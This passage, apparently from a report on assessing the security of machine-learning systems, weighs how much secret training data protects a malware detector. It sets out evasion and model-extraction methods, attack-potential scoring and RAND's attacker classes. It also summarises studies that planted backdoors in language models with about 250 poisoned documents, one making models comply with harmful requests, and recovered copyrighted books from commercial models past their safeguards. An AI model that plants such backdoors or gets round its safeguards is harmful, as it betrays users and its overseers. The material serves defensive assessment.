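| Using a different type of classifier as surrogate | 34% | 29% |

Without the training data, the attacker did nine percentage points worse in one attack and five in the other. If PDFrate had flagged every file that scored 50% or more, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed in each of the four cases. The stand-in data was not even a very good match, since a surrogate trained on it classified only 61% of the real training files correctly.

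The attacker without the data was much worse at predicting the outcome. When imitating harmless files, this attacker expected a median score of about 18% based on the surrogate, but got 37%. The attacker with the real data expected 29% and got 28%. As in the image experiments, secrecy left the attacker less certain, but here it did not prevent the attack.

PDFrate was an easy target in some respects. Its makers had documented most of its features, and they did not retrain it regularly. Šrndić and Laskov also tested only attackers who knew many of the features, and found that knowing the features mattered more than knowing the training data.

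### What the FAIL experiments add

Suciu and colleagues limited the attacker along one dimension of the FAIL model at a time, which allows a similar comparison. In their evasion test on handwritten digits, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker with only 70% of the training data succeeded 18% of the time, although the success rate on the surrogate model was 93%.

The fall in success rate from 80% to 18% reflects both the missing training data and the use of a surrogate model. The attacker with full knowledge worked on the victim model itself, while the attacker without the training data had to use a surrogate. Attackers who lacked only the exact architecture also had to use a surrogate, and they succeeded just 10% and 20% of the time. Much of the fall may therefore come from using a surrogate rather than from the missing data.

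Suciu and colleagues also tested poisoning, with an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen target. On a detector of Android malware, the results depended on the training data as follows:

| Training data the attacker had | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of the victim's | 50% |
| A tenth of the victim's | 27% |
| None of the victim's, but a similar collection a tenth of the size | 21% |
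| None of the victim's, but a similar collection about half the size | 29% |

Keeping the training data secret cut this attack's success roughly in half. But an attacker with a large collection of similar files did about as well as one with a tenth of the real training files, so a partial leak may help an attacker no more than collecting similar files would. Secrecy made much less difference on an image classifier, where the same attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and 62% to 69% of the time with less data.

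Hiding the features worked better than hiding the training data. Attackers who knew only 20% or 60% of the malware detector's features succeeded at most 12% of the time. Suciu and colleagues suggest that secret features could lead to effective defences. The imaginary vendor could try this in the cloud by keeping secret what its dynamic model measures, but not on customers' computers, where people can take the software apart.

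### Who can assemble a substitute

The claim that few actors have the training data is often true of the vendor's own files, since most of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed gave third parties no access to their training data. But an attacker can often manage with other files. For PDF malware, files from a virus-scanning site and a search engine were enough.

Substitute training data is harder to collect in some fields than in others. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. A patient who wants drugs might try to fool the model, but would first need labeled pictures of people in pain. Medicine has many competing definitions and scales of pain, so the patient would probably not know which labels the hospital uses. An assessor should therefore ask how hard it would be to collect and label similar data, as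 well as who has a copy of the original.

### Queries in place of data

An attacker who can query the victim model may not need to find labelled data, because the model's outputs can serve as labels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes an attacker who starts without the training data or the model and builds a surrogate by model extraction, using made-up inputs. Richards and colleagues observe that the victim model's outputs also carry information about its whole training set, because that set shaped the model.

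Attack inputs developed on the surrogates fooled models on three commercial services. They succeeded 84.24% of the time against a model hosted by MetaMind, 96.19% against one hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

The researchers had created these models under their own account, so the attacks did not defeat the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that Google intended the service for customers who train models on their own data. Google's ready-made image classifier, which it had trained on large amounts of its own data, was a separate service. The experiments are good evidence that queries can replace training data, but they do not show how many queries a large commercial model would take.

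In the 2018 paper, attackers also targeted a commercial classifier from Clarifai without querying it, using surrogates trained on the public ImageNet dataset. Only 18% of their targeted examples worked. The gap between 18% and the rates above exaggerates the value of queries, because a targeted example has to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer.

Cost limits the use of surrogates against very large models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that only a handful of companies could imitate GPT-3 with a surrogate, that they would be easy to trace, and that they usually have other concerns. If Anthropic's allegations about three Chinese laboratories are true, some AI companies do copy competitors' models, though not to evade a classifier.

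An attacker could probably extract the malware vendor's cloud model, because trial licences allow 70,000 queries, which is enough for many published extraction attacks. A vendor that relies on secret data should therefore put at least as much effort into limiting queries as into keeping the data secret.

### Models that reveal their training data

Secret data can also leak through the model. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover the text of books from four commercial language models. They had only the access of an ordinary customer, who sends prompts and reads responses. They counted the share of each book that came back in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

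| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Each row describes a single run, with different settings for each model, so Ahmed and colleagues do not claim the table ranks the models by risk. The example is also extreme. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They mainly chose books that another language model had memorised unusually well, and they supplied the opening words. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems in December.

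Recovering a whole book is serious for a publisher but less useful to someone who wants to build a surrogate, because anyone who can supply the opening words of a well-known book can probably get the rest elsewhere. The method also does not work on a malware detector, which returns verdicts and scores and cannot output its training files.

A detector can still leak facts about its data, such as whether a particular file was in the training set. But Salem and colleagues note that most of these membership attacks assume the attacker already has data similar to the training set. Such an attacker can often build a surrogate anyway, so these leaks probably do little to help evasion.

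Attacks that reveal information about the training data matter more if the vendor has promised someone confidentiality. An attack's average success rate can then mislead, because an attack that does no better than chance over the whole training set may still work reliably on a few unusual records. A vendor that holds a rare malware sample from a client should test separately whether attacks work on that sample.

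### Writing to data that nobody outside can read

Keeping training data secret does not prevent poisoning if outsiders can add to the data, as they can when a developer collects public web pages or customers' files. Users can also poison a model that keeps learning from its conversations with them. Raff and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned this way, produced racist tweets after Twitter users poisoned it.

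Nicholas Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2023 that an attacker could feasibly alter the public web to poison pretraining data, the large collections from which language models first learn. The difficulty then depends on how much text the attacker must place. Researchers had usually assumed this was a percentage of the training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

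They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. To plant a backdoor, they put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A model with the backdoor would produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Three runs of each combination, with some variation in the amount of clean data, brought the total to 72 models.

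The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and with 500, but not with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. The measure was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly as much text as three or four novels. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

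Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning data, and the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. In both, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The result has limits that a security claim should respect:

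- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many current models are far larger.
- The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so the experiments do not show how many would survive a developer's filters.
- Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.
- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it during pretraining.

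Within these limits, secrecy gives little protection against this attack. The attacker does not need to know what else is in the training set, and a larger collection of clean text did not help the defender. Secrecy helps more against an attacker who wants one particular file misclassified, as the results on Android malware showed. Even there, the attack needed few poisoned examples. An attacker with full knowledge used an average of 77 apps in a training set of about 85,000.

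An attacker who can add training data may still not control its labels. An outsider can submit a file to a malware vendor, but the vendor decides whether to label it malicious. Suciu and colleagues got around this with poisoned apps that looked harmless. They started with apps that VirusTotal rated as harmless, and 89% of the poisoned versions kept that rating.

It is unclear how common poisoning is. Raff and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks that recorded no real-life cases, but a well-made backdoor would be hard to notice. An assessor can check where the data came from. Raff and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures to guard against poisoning. These let a developer detect changes made after a supplier signed the data, but they do not help if the supplier collected a page that was already poisoned.

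### When secrecy buys much, little or nothing

Keeping training data secret probably protects a model most in cases like the hospital's, where outsiders can neither inspect nor query the model, labelled data is scarce, and a failed attempt may have consequences for the attacker. No experiment has measured the benefit in such a setting, so the hospital would have to test it.

Keeping the training data secret probably gives the malware vendor's cloud model little protection against evasion, because malware samples are easy to collect and customers can send queries. The nearest available estimate of the effect is the loss of five to nine percentage points on PDFrate, although it comes from a different kind of file and an older type of model. Secrecy would help more if the vendor revealed only verdicts and caught linked accounts quickly, because an attacker would have more trouble checking the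 surrogate against the real model.

Keeping training data secret gives no protection against evasion of the static model, since customers can read its parameters. It also gives almost no protection against a backdoor planted through files that the vendor collects from the public. In both cases, the money used for secrecy would be better spent on other measures, such as checking where training files come from.

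The vendor can measure the middle case directly. One team builds a surrogate using only data that outsiders could obtain, and a second team builds one using the real training set. Both run the same attack on the cloud model with the same query budget, and they repeat it several times because success can vary widely between runs. The difference in their success rates shows how much secrecy protects against that attack. The vendor should publish both rates, because the second team's rate is the one customers will have to rely on if the training data leaks.

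## Rating what an attack costs

The two-team test measures how often an attack works with and without the secret data. A security claim also has to include how much effort the attack takes, and "hard to attack" is too vague for a customer to check. Certification laboratories instead score this effort with a number called attack potential. They work under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards.

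Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) lists the points currently used to rate attacks. According to atsec (2024), a security testing firm, this edition has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022, and certifiers stopped accepting most new evaluations under the older edition after June 2024. Common Criteria (2025) has since collected corrections to the text, which an evaluator should check before scoring an attack for a certificate.

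### Five factors and their points

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find, develop and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; each further month adds 3 points up to four months (13), then 2 points up to six (17); anything longer earns 19 |
| Expertise, in the technology and in attacking it | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
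| Knowledge of this particular product | public 0; restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3; sensitive (only certain teams at the developer) 7; critical (a few individuals) 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy (under a day, fewer than 10 copies of the product) 1; moderate (under a month, fewer than 100 copies) 4; difficult (anything more) 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

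Time, expertise and equipment are parts of an attacker's capability, while the other two factors measure how hard it is to get access. Attackers can often trade one factor for another, for example by buying better equipment to save time. Evaluators give no points for motivation, because they can rarely turn it into a probability of attack.

The evaluator adds up the points and looks up the total:

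| Total | Attack potential needed | Strongest attackers the product can still claim to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The last column applies to attacks that work, and one such attack is enough to fail a product. For example, if a vendor claims resistance to High attackers and an attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product fails.

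The methodology gives the example of a system that users unlock with a number of at least four digits. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible numbers, and the system allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. A layman with standard equipment can do this. The attack scores 1 point, which the example describes as too low for a rating, but the table in the same document rates everything from 0 to 9 points as Basic. Evaluators therefore need to state which interpretation they use, even for a simple attack.

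### Scoring one attack on the malware detector

Suppose an attacker wants to get ransomware past the vendor's cloud model. They train a surrogate model on records of how programs behave in a sandbox, look for changes to the ransomware's behaviour that lower the surrogate's score, and test a few altered files on the vendor's model through a trial licence.

The attacker's skill is the hardest factor to judge. In its version of the method for smart cards, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA distinguishes proficient attackers, who can follow a ready-made procedure, from experts, who can adapt a procedure or devise a new one. Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for attacking dynamic models, so this attack probably needs an expert.

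The other entries in the table are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible for this imaginary product:

| Factor | Public training data | Secret data, which the attacker obtains | Secret data, which the attacker replaces | After a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | two weeks: 2 | two weeks: 2 | one month: 4 | two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | sensitive: 7 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
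| Window | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **9, Basic** | **16, Moderate** | **11, Enhanced-Basic** | **9, Basic** |

Common Criteria rates an attack by the minimum attack potential that is enough to carry it out. The attacker here can collect other malware instead of using the vendor's own files, which takes only some extra time. Secrecy therefore adds 2 points, which brings the score to 11 and raises the rating by one band. An evaluator who assumes that the attacker must have the vendor's files would add 7 points and wrongly rate the attack Moderate.

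A public leak removes both points. A smaller leak might change nothing. If the vendor shared the data with a partner under a confidentiality agreement, the knowledge would count as restricted, and the attack using the real data would score 12 points. Collecting substitute files would still give a lower score.

The change of band depends on how much skill we assume the attack requires. If someone published a tool that a proficient attacker could use, the attack would score 6 points with public data and 8 with secret data. Both totals are in the Basic band, so secrecy would no longer affect the rating. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. Two competent assessors could easily differ by 2 points, so a vendor should publish the points and the reasons for them along with the rating.

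The score also leaves out how often the attack works. Suppose that 40% of altered files pass when the attacker has the real data and 20% when they don't. If the tries are independent, the attacker needs an average of 2.5 tries with the data and 5 without it. That difference is too small to add any points to the score for a customer who can submit 200 files a day, but an attacker who gets only one try is twice as likely to succeed with the data.

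### The cheapest way past the whole product

Files that the static model confidently accepts never reach the cloud model, so an attacker can attack a customer's copy of the static model instead.

If an expert needs two weeks to reverse-engineer the software and find a reliable alteration, the attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 0 for the other factors. The total is 8 whether or not the training data is secret, so the detector as a whole gets a Basic rating. The 2 points that secrecy adds to the cloud model don't change that rating until the vendor fixes the static model.

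Scoring attacks separately can also make a product look stronger than it is, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit. Common Criteria warns evaluators that several weaknesses together may justify a lower rating than any of them alone.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The 8 points measure the first attacker's effort. A second attacker may need almost no skill or time, as with the strings that defeated Cylance's detector.

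Smart-card evaluators give separate scores to identification, which is the work of creating and demonstrating an attack, and exploitation, which is the work of carrying it out on another copy of the product. They assume that a different person does the exploitation, using a script the first attacker wrote. ENISA explains that organisations relying on the certificates need both scores because someone may publish the script on the internet. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, evaluators give exploitation no points.

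The scheme covers smart cards and similar devices, but its points show what the split would mean for the static model. Suppose again that an expert finds the attack in two weeks. The table compares repeating it with a published list of strings and repeating it if every customer had a different model that needed a new attack:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it with the published strings | Repeating it on a different model |
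|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **2** | **12** |

The evaluator adds the points for finding the attack to the points for repeating it. With the published strings, the sum is 11, and a product needs at least 16 for any rating. With different models, the sum is 21, which is enough to claim resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers. The next two bands, Moderate and High, start at 25 and 31. The first attacker did the same work in both cases, so the 10-point difference comes entirely from whether others can copy the attack.

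These points come from a February 2025 draft. ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text dated December 2025 as the applicable version. The bands appear unchanged in May 2026 slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips.

Many attacks on machine learning are easy to copy. An attacker can share a list of strings, a prompt that gets past a language model's safeguards, or a complete surrogate model that others can use to make their own attacks. Giving each customer a different model would make attacks harder to repeat only if an attack on one model failed on the others, and attacks often transfer. A vendor can stop a published attack by patching the weakness it exploits, provided the patch works and customers install it.

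ENISA treats full sharing among attackers as the worst case and notes that rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack to themselves. This seems likely for malware too, because an attack that becomes public tends to get fixed. But a vendor can't base a claim on criminals keeping attacks secret, and security researchers have their own reasons to publish them.

Adding the scores for the two stages can hide how easy an attack is to repeat. Suppose several experts need five months, bespoke equipment and critical information to find an attack. Under the smart-card points, this stage scores 24. If a layman can then repeat the attack with a score of 2, the total is 26, and the product can claim resistance to Moderate attackers, although anyone with the script can defeat it. An assessor of a learned model should therefore report the two scores separately.

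The effort needed to find an attack also changes with time, which is one more reason to date a security claim. When smart-card evaluators develop a new method of attack, they award points for developing it only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, they treat the method as available to everyone.

Schemes for other products have adopted the split. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) uses it for passwordless sign-in software, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* uses it for hardware security boxes.

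### How smart-card evaluators score a secret

Smart-card laboratories deal with a close parallel to secret training data when they use machine learning to attack chips. An attacker can train a model on measurements, such as power consumption, from a chip whose secrets are known, and then use the model to recover another chip's secrets. The attack needs a training chip, much as a transfer attack on the malware detector needs training files.

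To save time, the developer may lend the laboratory a special chip with known secrets. The evaluator then scores the attack twice. The first score rates the attack as the laboratory performed it and adds points for how well the developer guards such chips: 2 if they are restricted, 5 if sensitive and 9 if critical. The second score is for an attacker who has no special chip. Normally the lower score counts, but if the two are far apart, the evaluator has to investigate why.

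The malware vendor could score its two-team test the same way. One team has the real training set, which most attackers don't have, so its score should include points for obtaining the data. The team with outside data needs no such points, but it may spend more time. If both attacks succeed at the rate in the vendor's claim, the vendor should use the lower total.

ENISA also has a rule for "sibling products", which are products on the market that share useful features with the target but have fewer protections. An attacker might practice on one instead of the target. If anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has published that it works as a substitute, the evaluator rates it as restricted, which adds 2 points for the effort of finding it. By analogy, a public malware collection that resembles the vendor's data should add very few points to the rating, and none once someone has published the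 resemblance.

### Biometric systems and road vehicles

Evaluators already apply this kind of scoring to some learned models. In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a moulded fingerprint. If the system uses a learned model, the attack is a physical form of evasion.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (second edition, 2023) covers tests of defences against presentation attacks. Testers report a separate error rate for each kind of fake, because an average could hide one fake that nearly always works. ISO/IEC 19989, a three-part standard from 2020, adapts Common Criteria evaluation to biometric systems, including the calculation of attack potential.

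The FIDO Alliance also certifies biometric components. Its scheme sorts fakes into levels by the time, skill and equipment they need and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data. For example, a photograph from social media is easier to get than a detailed scan of a face. A laboratory then measures how often fakes at a given level succeed. The results show both how difficult an attack is and how often it works, and a security claim needs both.

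Carmakers use a related method. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes attack potential as one of three ways to rate how feasible an attack is. It uses the same five factors but reverses the result, so an attack with few points has high feasibility. The standard covers vehicle electronics in general, so an engineer who applies it to a model that recognises road signs still has to decide how to score things such as knowledge of the training data.

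### Ranking many attacks with FRAME

Scoring every possible attack by hand would take a long time. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated way to rank attacks on a machine-learning system. A language model first rewrites 33 questions to suit the system. Someone who knows the system then answers them with one threat actor in mind, such as a customer or an employee.

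Two questions are how easily the threat actor could learn exactly which data trained the model and how easily they could find or create a similar dataset. FRAME lists attacks that use the real data separately from those that use a substitute, so keeping the data secret lowers the scores of only the first group. This avoids the mistake of adding 7 points to every attack on the malware detector.

FRAME calculates the risk of each attack in five steps:

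1. Convert the answers that are relevant to the attack into numbers from 0 to 1, and multiply them to get its feasibility, F. Three conditions at 0.8 give about 0.51, and five give about 0.33.
2. Take the logarithm of F and rescale it to run from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible.
3. Multiply the result by a success rate from published research to get a likelihood, L.
4. Do this for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combine them as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
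5. Multiply by the harm the attack would cause and then by 10, with a maximum score of 10.

The formula for harm contains an error. As printed, it multiplies (1 − severity) across the possible harms, so the result falls as the harms get worse, contrary to the accompanying text. The intended formula is probably 1 minus that product.

The success rates come from a database the researchers built by having ChatGPT-4o extract results from papers published since 2010. They checked 50 random records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. When no paper matches the system closely, FRAME takes a weighted average of looser matches. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, so a malware detector has fewer close matches than an image classifier.

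Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, which rated customer reviews, detected malware in email, steered traffic in a mobile network, ranked images by quality, directed satellite beams and judged the relevance of products. For the review system, they assumed an attacker who could pose as a buyer. Evasion by repeatedly submitting reviews and watching where they appeared scored highest, at 5.98. Evasion through a surrogate model trained on similar data came second, at 5.59. Public reviews could supply that data, so the attacker had little need for the system's own training set.

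The people who worked on each system generally agreed that FRAME had identified the main risks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning rated its overall accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10 across the six systems.

### How far to trust FRAME's scores

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than the 9 out of 10 suggests. They saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and they discussed each system and filled in one questionnaire together, so a plausible ranking could have influenced all three experts. The system owners also saw the results before they agreed, and those results were based on the owners' own answers. A stronger test would have experts rank the attacks separately, before seeing FRAME's output, and then attack the systems to see which rankings were right.

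The owner's answers have a large effect because FRAME multiplies them. If an owner rates a necessary condition as impossible when it is only difficult, the attack's score falls to zero. Owners may also overestimate how rare their data is, since few will have tried to assemble a substitute. FRAME does at least include data rarity, but someone outside the company might estimate it better.

The success rates have a different weakness because they come from laboratory papers, which mostly describe attacks that worked under conditions the researchers chose. The questionnaire also omits the number of queries an attacker can make, which the experts suggested adding. FRAME would therefore have no direct way to distinguish an attacker who can make 200 queries to the malware detector's cloud model from one who can make 70,000.

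The rescaling in step 2 creates another problem if, as the description suggests, it compares only the attacks on the system being assessed. If the vendor made every attack ten times less feasible, each logarithm would fall by the same amount, so the rescaled values would barely change. The score can show which attack on a system deserves attention first, but not whether the system has become safer or is safer than another.

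FRAME's method for updating scores after a defence has a similar flaw. When adversarial training reduces an attack's success rate to 30%, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by 0.3, which takes the top attack on the review system from 5.98 to 1.80. This is correct only if the attack originally succeeded every time, because the old score already includes the old success rate. If that rate was 60%, the defence has only halved the attacker's success, and the new score should be 2.99.

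FRAME also combines an attack's cost with the harm it does. In the email malware system, privacy attacks ranked unexpectedly high because the emails were sensitive and legally protected. Such a ranking helps a company decide what to fix first, but is a poor measure of how many people could carry out the attacks. The malware vendor could use FRAME to choose a few attacks to examine, then score the cost of finding and repeating each one.

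## Counting the attackers who have both the access and the means

After working out what an attack requires, an assessor estimates how many attackers could meet those requirements. The assessor starts with everyone who has the necessary access, narrows that group to those capable of carrying out the attack, and then to those with a motive.

This order puts the best evidence first. A vendor can count who has access from its own records of licences and staff accounts. Capability is harder to judge, but the attack's score gives some guidance. Motive is the hardest, because it leaves few traces before an attack and can change suddenly. An engineer with no reason to steal a model may have one after losing their job. The assessor should therefore record how many attackers remain after each step, so that only the last step has to be redone if motives change.

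Suppose the malware vendor wants to know how likely it is that someone will steal the dynamic model from its cloud within a year. An illustrative count might look like this:

| Step | Staff | Outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Have access, or could try to break in | 40 | anyone online |
| Could copy the model before the vendor stops them | 25 | about 300 |
| Have a reason to do it | 1 to 5 | 4 to 95 |

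The count for the vendor is 5 to 100 qualified attackers. The access step removes no outsiders here, because an intruder with enough skill can create their own access. In other cases it removes nearly everyone. For example, few people can put their face in front of a hospital's pain-scoring camera. The step removes no one in the case of a public chatbot, because anyone can open an account.

Each separate operation should count as one attacker, regardless of how many people take part. Ten criminals who work together count as one attacker, and an intelligence agency that runs three unrelated operations against the vendor counts as three.

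### RAND's five classes of attacker

The capability step needs a scale. One comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by an American research organisation on how to stop thieves from copying the parameters (weights) of large AI models. It sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5:

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|
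| OC1: amateur attempts | one person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | one broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but significant access |
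| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

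Each class describes an operation, so one group can fall into different classes. When a capable criminal group aims the same attack at thousands of companies, RAND counts the operation as OC2. If the group picked one company and spent months on it, the operation could be OC3. The motive step can change the result of the capability step, because an attacker who badly wants this vendor's model will spend more to get it. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most.

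Insiders fit this scale badly because an engineer who can already read the parameters does not need a million dollars or a team of ten. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. Counting insiders separately, as in the vendor's table, is safer.

### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

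RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. With their help, it scored 38 methods that could contribute to stealing a model's weights. A score of 1 means that an operation in the class has up to a 20% chance of success with that method. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The last two rows of this table count the methods that reach a given score:

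| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that has a patch, in software nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
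| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Methods that score above 1, out of 38** | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| **Methods that score 4 or 5, out of 38** | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The number of available attack methods rises most between OC2 and OC3. A vendor that counts one determined syndicate among its attackers has to consider about twice as many methods as a vendor that faces only lone hackers. RAND writes that eight methods are out of reach for the first three classes but open to states, although by its scores there are nine.

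Each of these scores is too high to use as the probability that a method leads to a complete theft from a well-defended company. RAND counts a method as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. It also assumes an average technology company with only basic security, and it scores the most capable actor in each class. However, a thief can try several methods, which raises the overall chance of theft. The scores already account for attackers who decline a method because it is too risky or expensive, so an assessor should not subtract those attackers again.

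The scores are least well supported for states, the strongest attackers. RAND's experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about digital attacks than about spying or physical break-ins. RAND also warns that most state operations never become public, so estimates based on known cases will tend to be too low.

RAND considered models that fill terabytes of storage, and copying that much data is easier to notice. A malware classifier is probably far smaller, so a thief could get it out more quickly.

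### What a security level leaves out

RAND matches the five classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and a limit on queries from the same account. SL4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND assigns each defence to the level that matches the weakest class of attacker scoring above 1 on the method the defence blocks.

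This rule treats a chance of up to 20% as low enough to ignore, which, as RAND points out, is reasonable for one attempt but not for many. A security level identifies the class of attacker the system should stop, so a customer also needs to know how many such attackers there are.

A company that stops at SL2 also has a gap in its defenses, because SL2 assumes no insider threats. RAND calls these threats one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

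### Know-how that nobody can lock in one place

A model's weights are a file, so a company can put them on a few guarded servers and count who has access. The methods for building a good model are harder to contain, because they may exist in code, design documents, messages and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to cover these methods. They kept its five classes of attacker, drew on 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack.

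Six of those methods are new to the framework, including getting staff to talk, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A spy can easily steal an idea by overhearing a conversation, but not a terabyte of weights. The experts judged several methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems, feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

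The malware vendor also has know-how of this kind if it keeps secret which features its dynamic model measures. A colleague could pass on the most important features in one conversation. The access step then has to include everyone who has worked on the features, read the design documents or attended the relevant meetings, including people who have left the company.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the know-how so that few people have all of it. At their second level, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates the compartments with cryptography. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers face travel restrictions and may have to live on site.

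The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth the burden on research. Even the informal version would reduce the count for the vendor. If only six engineers know the full list of features, the assessor has six people to consider instead of the whole company.

### The arithmetic of many attackers

The vendor counted between 5 and 100 attackers who might steal its cloud model. Let q be the probability that any one of them succeeds within a year, and n the number of attackers. If their results are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

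1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody has measured q, but if it were 1%, the yearly risk would be 4.9% with 5 attackers and 63% with 100. The vendor might accept a 4.9% risk but probably not a 63% one, and the two figures differ only because the vendor is unsure how many attackers there are.

Different classes of attacker need different values of q. Suppose the vendor faces 1,000 amateurs with a 0.01% chance of success each, ten criminal groups with a 2% chance each and one state operation with a 30% chance. The probability of at least one success is 48%. Removing all the amateurs would lower it to 43%, while removing the state operation would lower it to 26%, so many weak attackers can add less risk than one strong attacker.

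The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all the attackers face the same defence. If it has a serious flaw, the flaw is there for everyone. Suppose the defence is equally likely to be unbreakable (q = 0) or weak (q = 2%). The average is still 1%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds is now:

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

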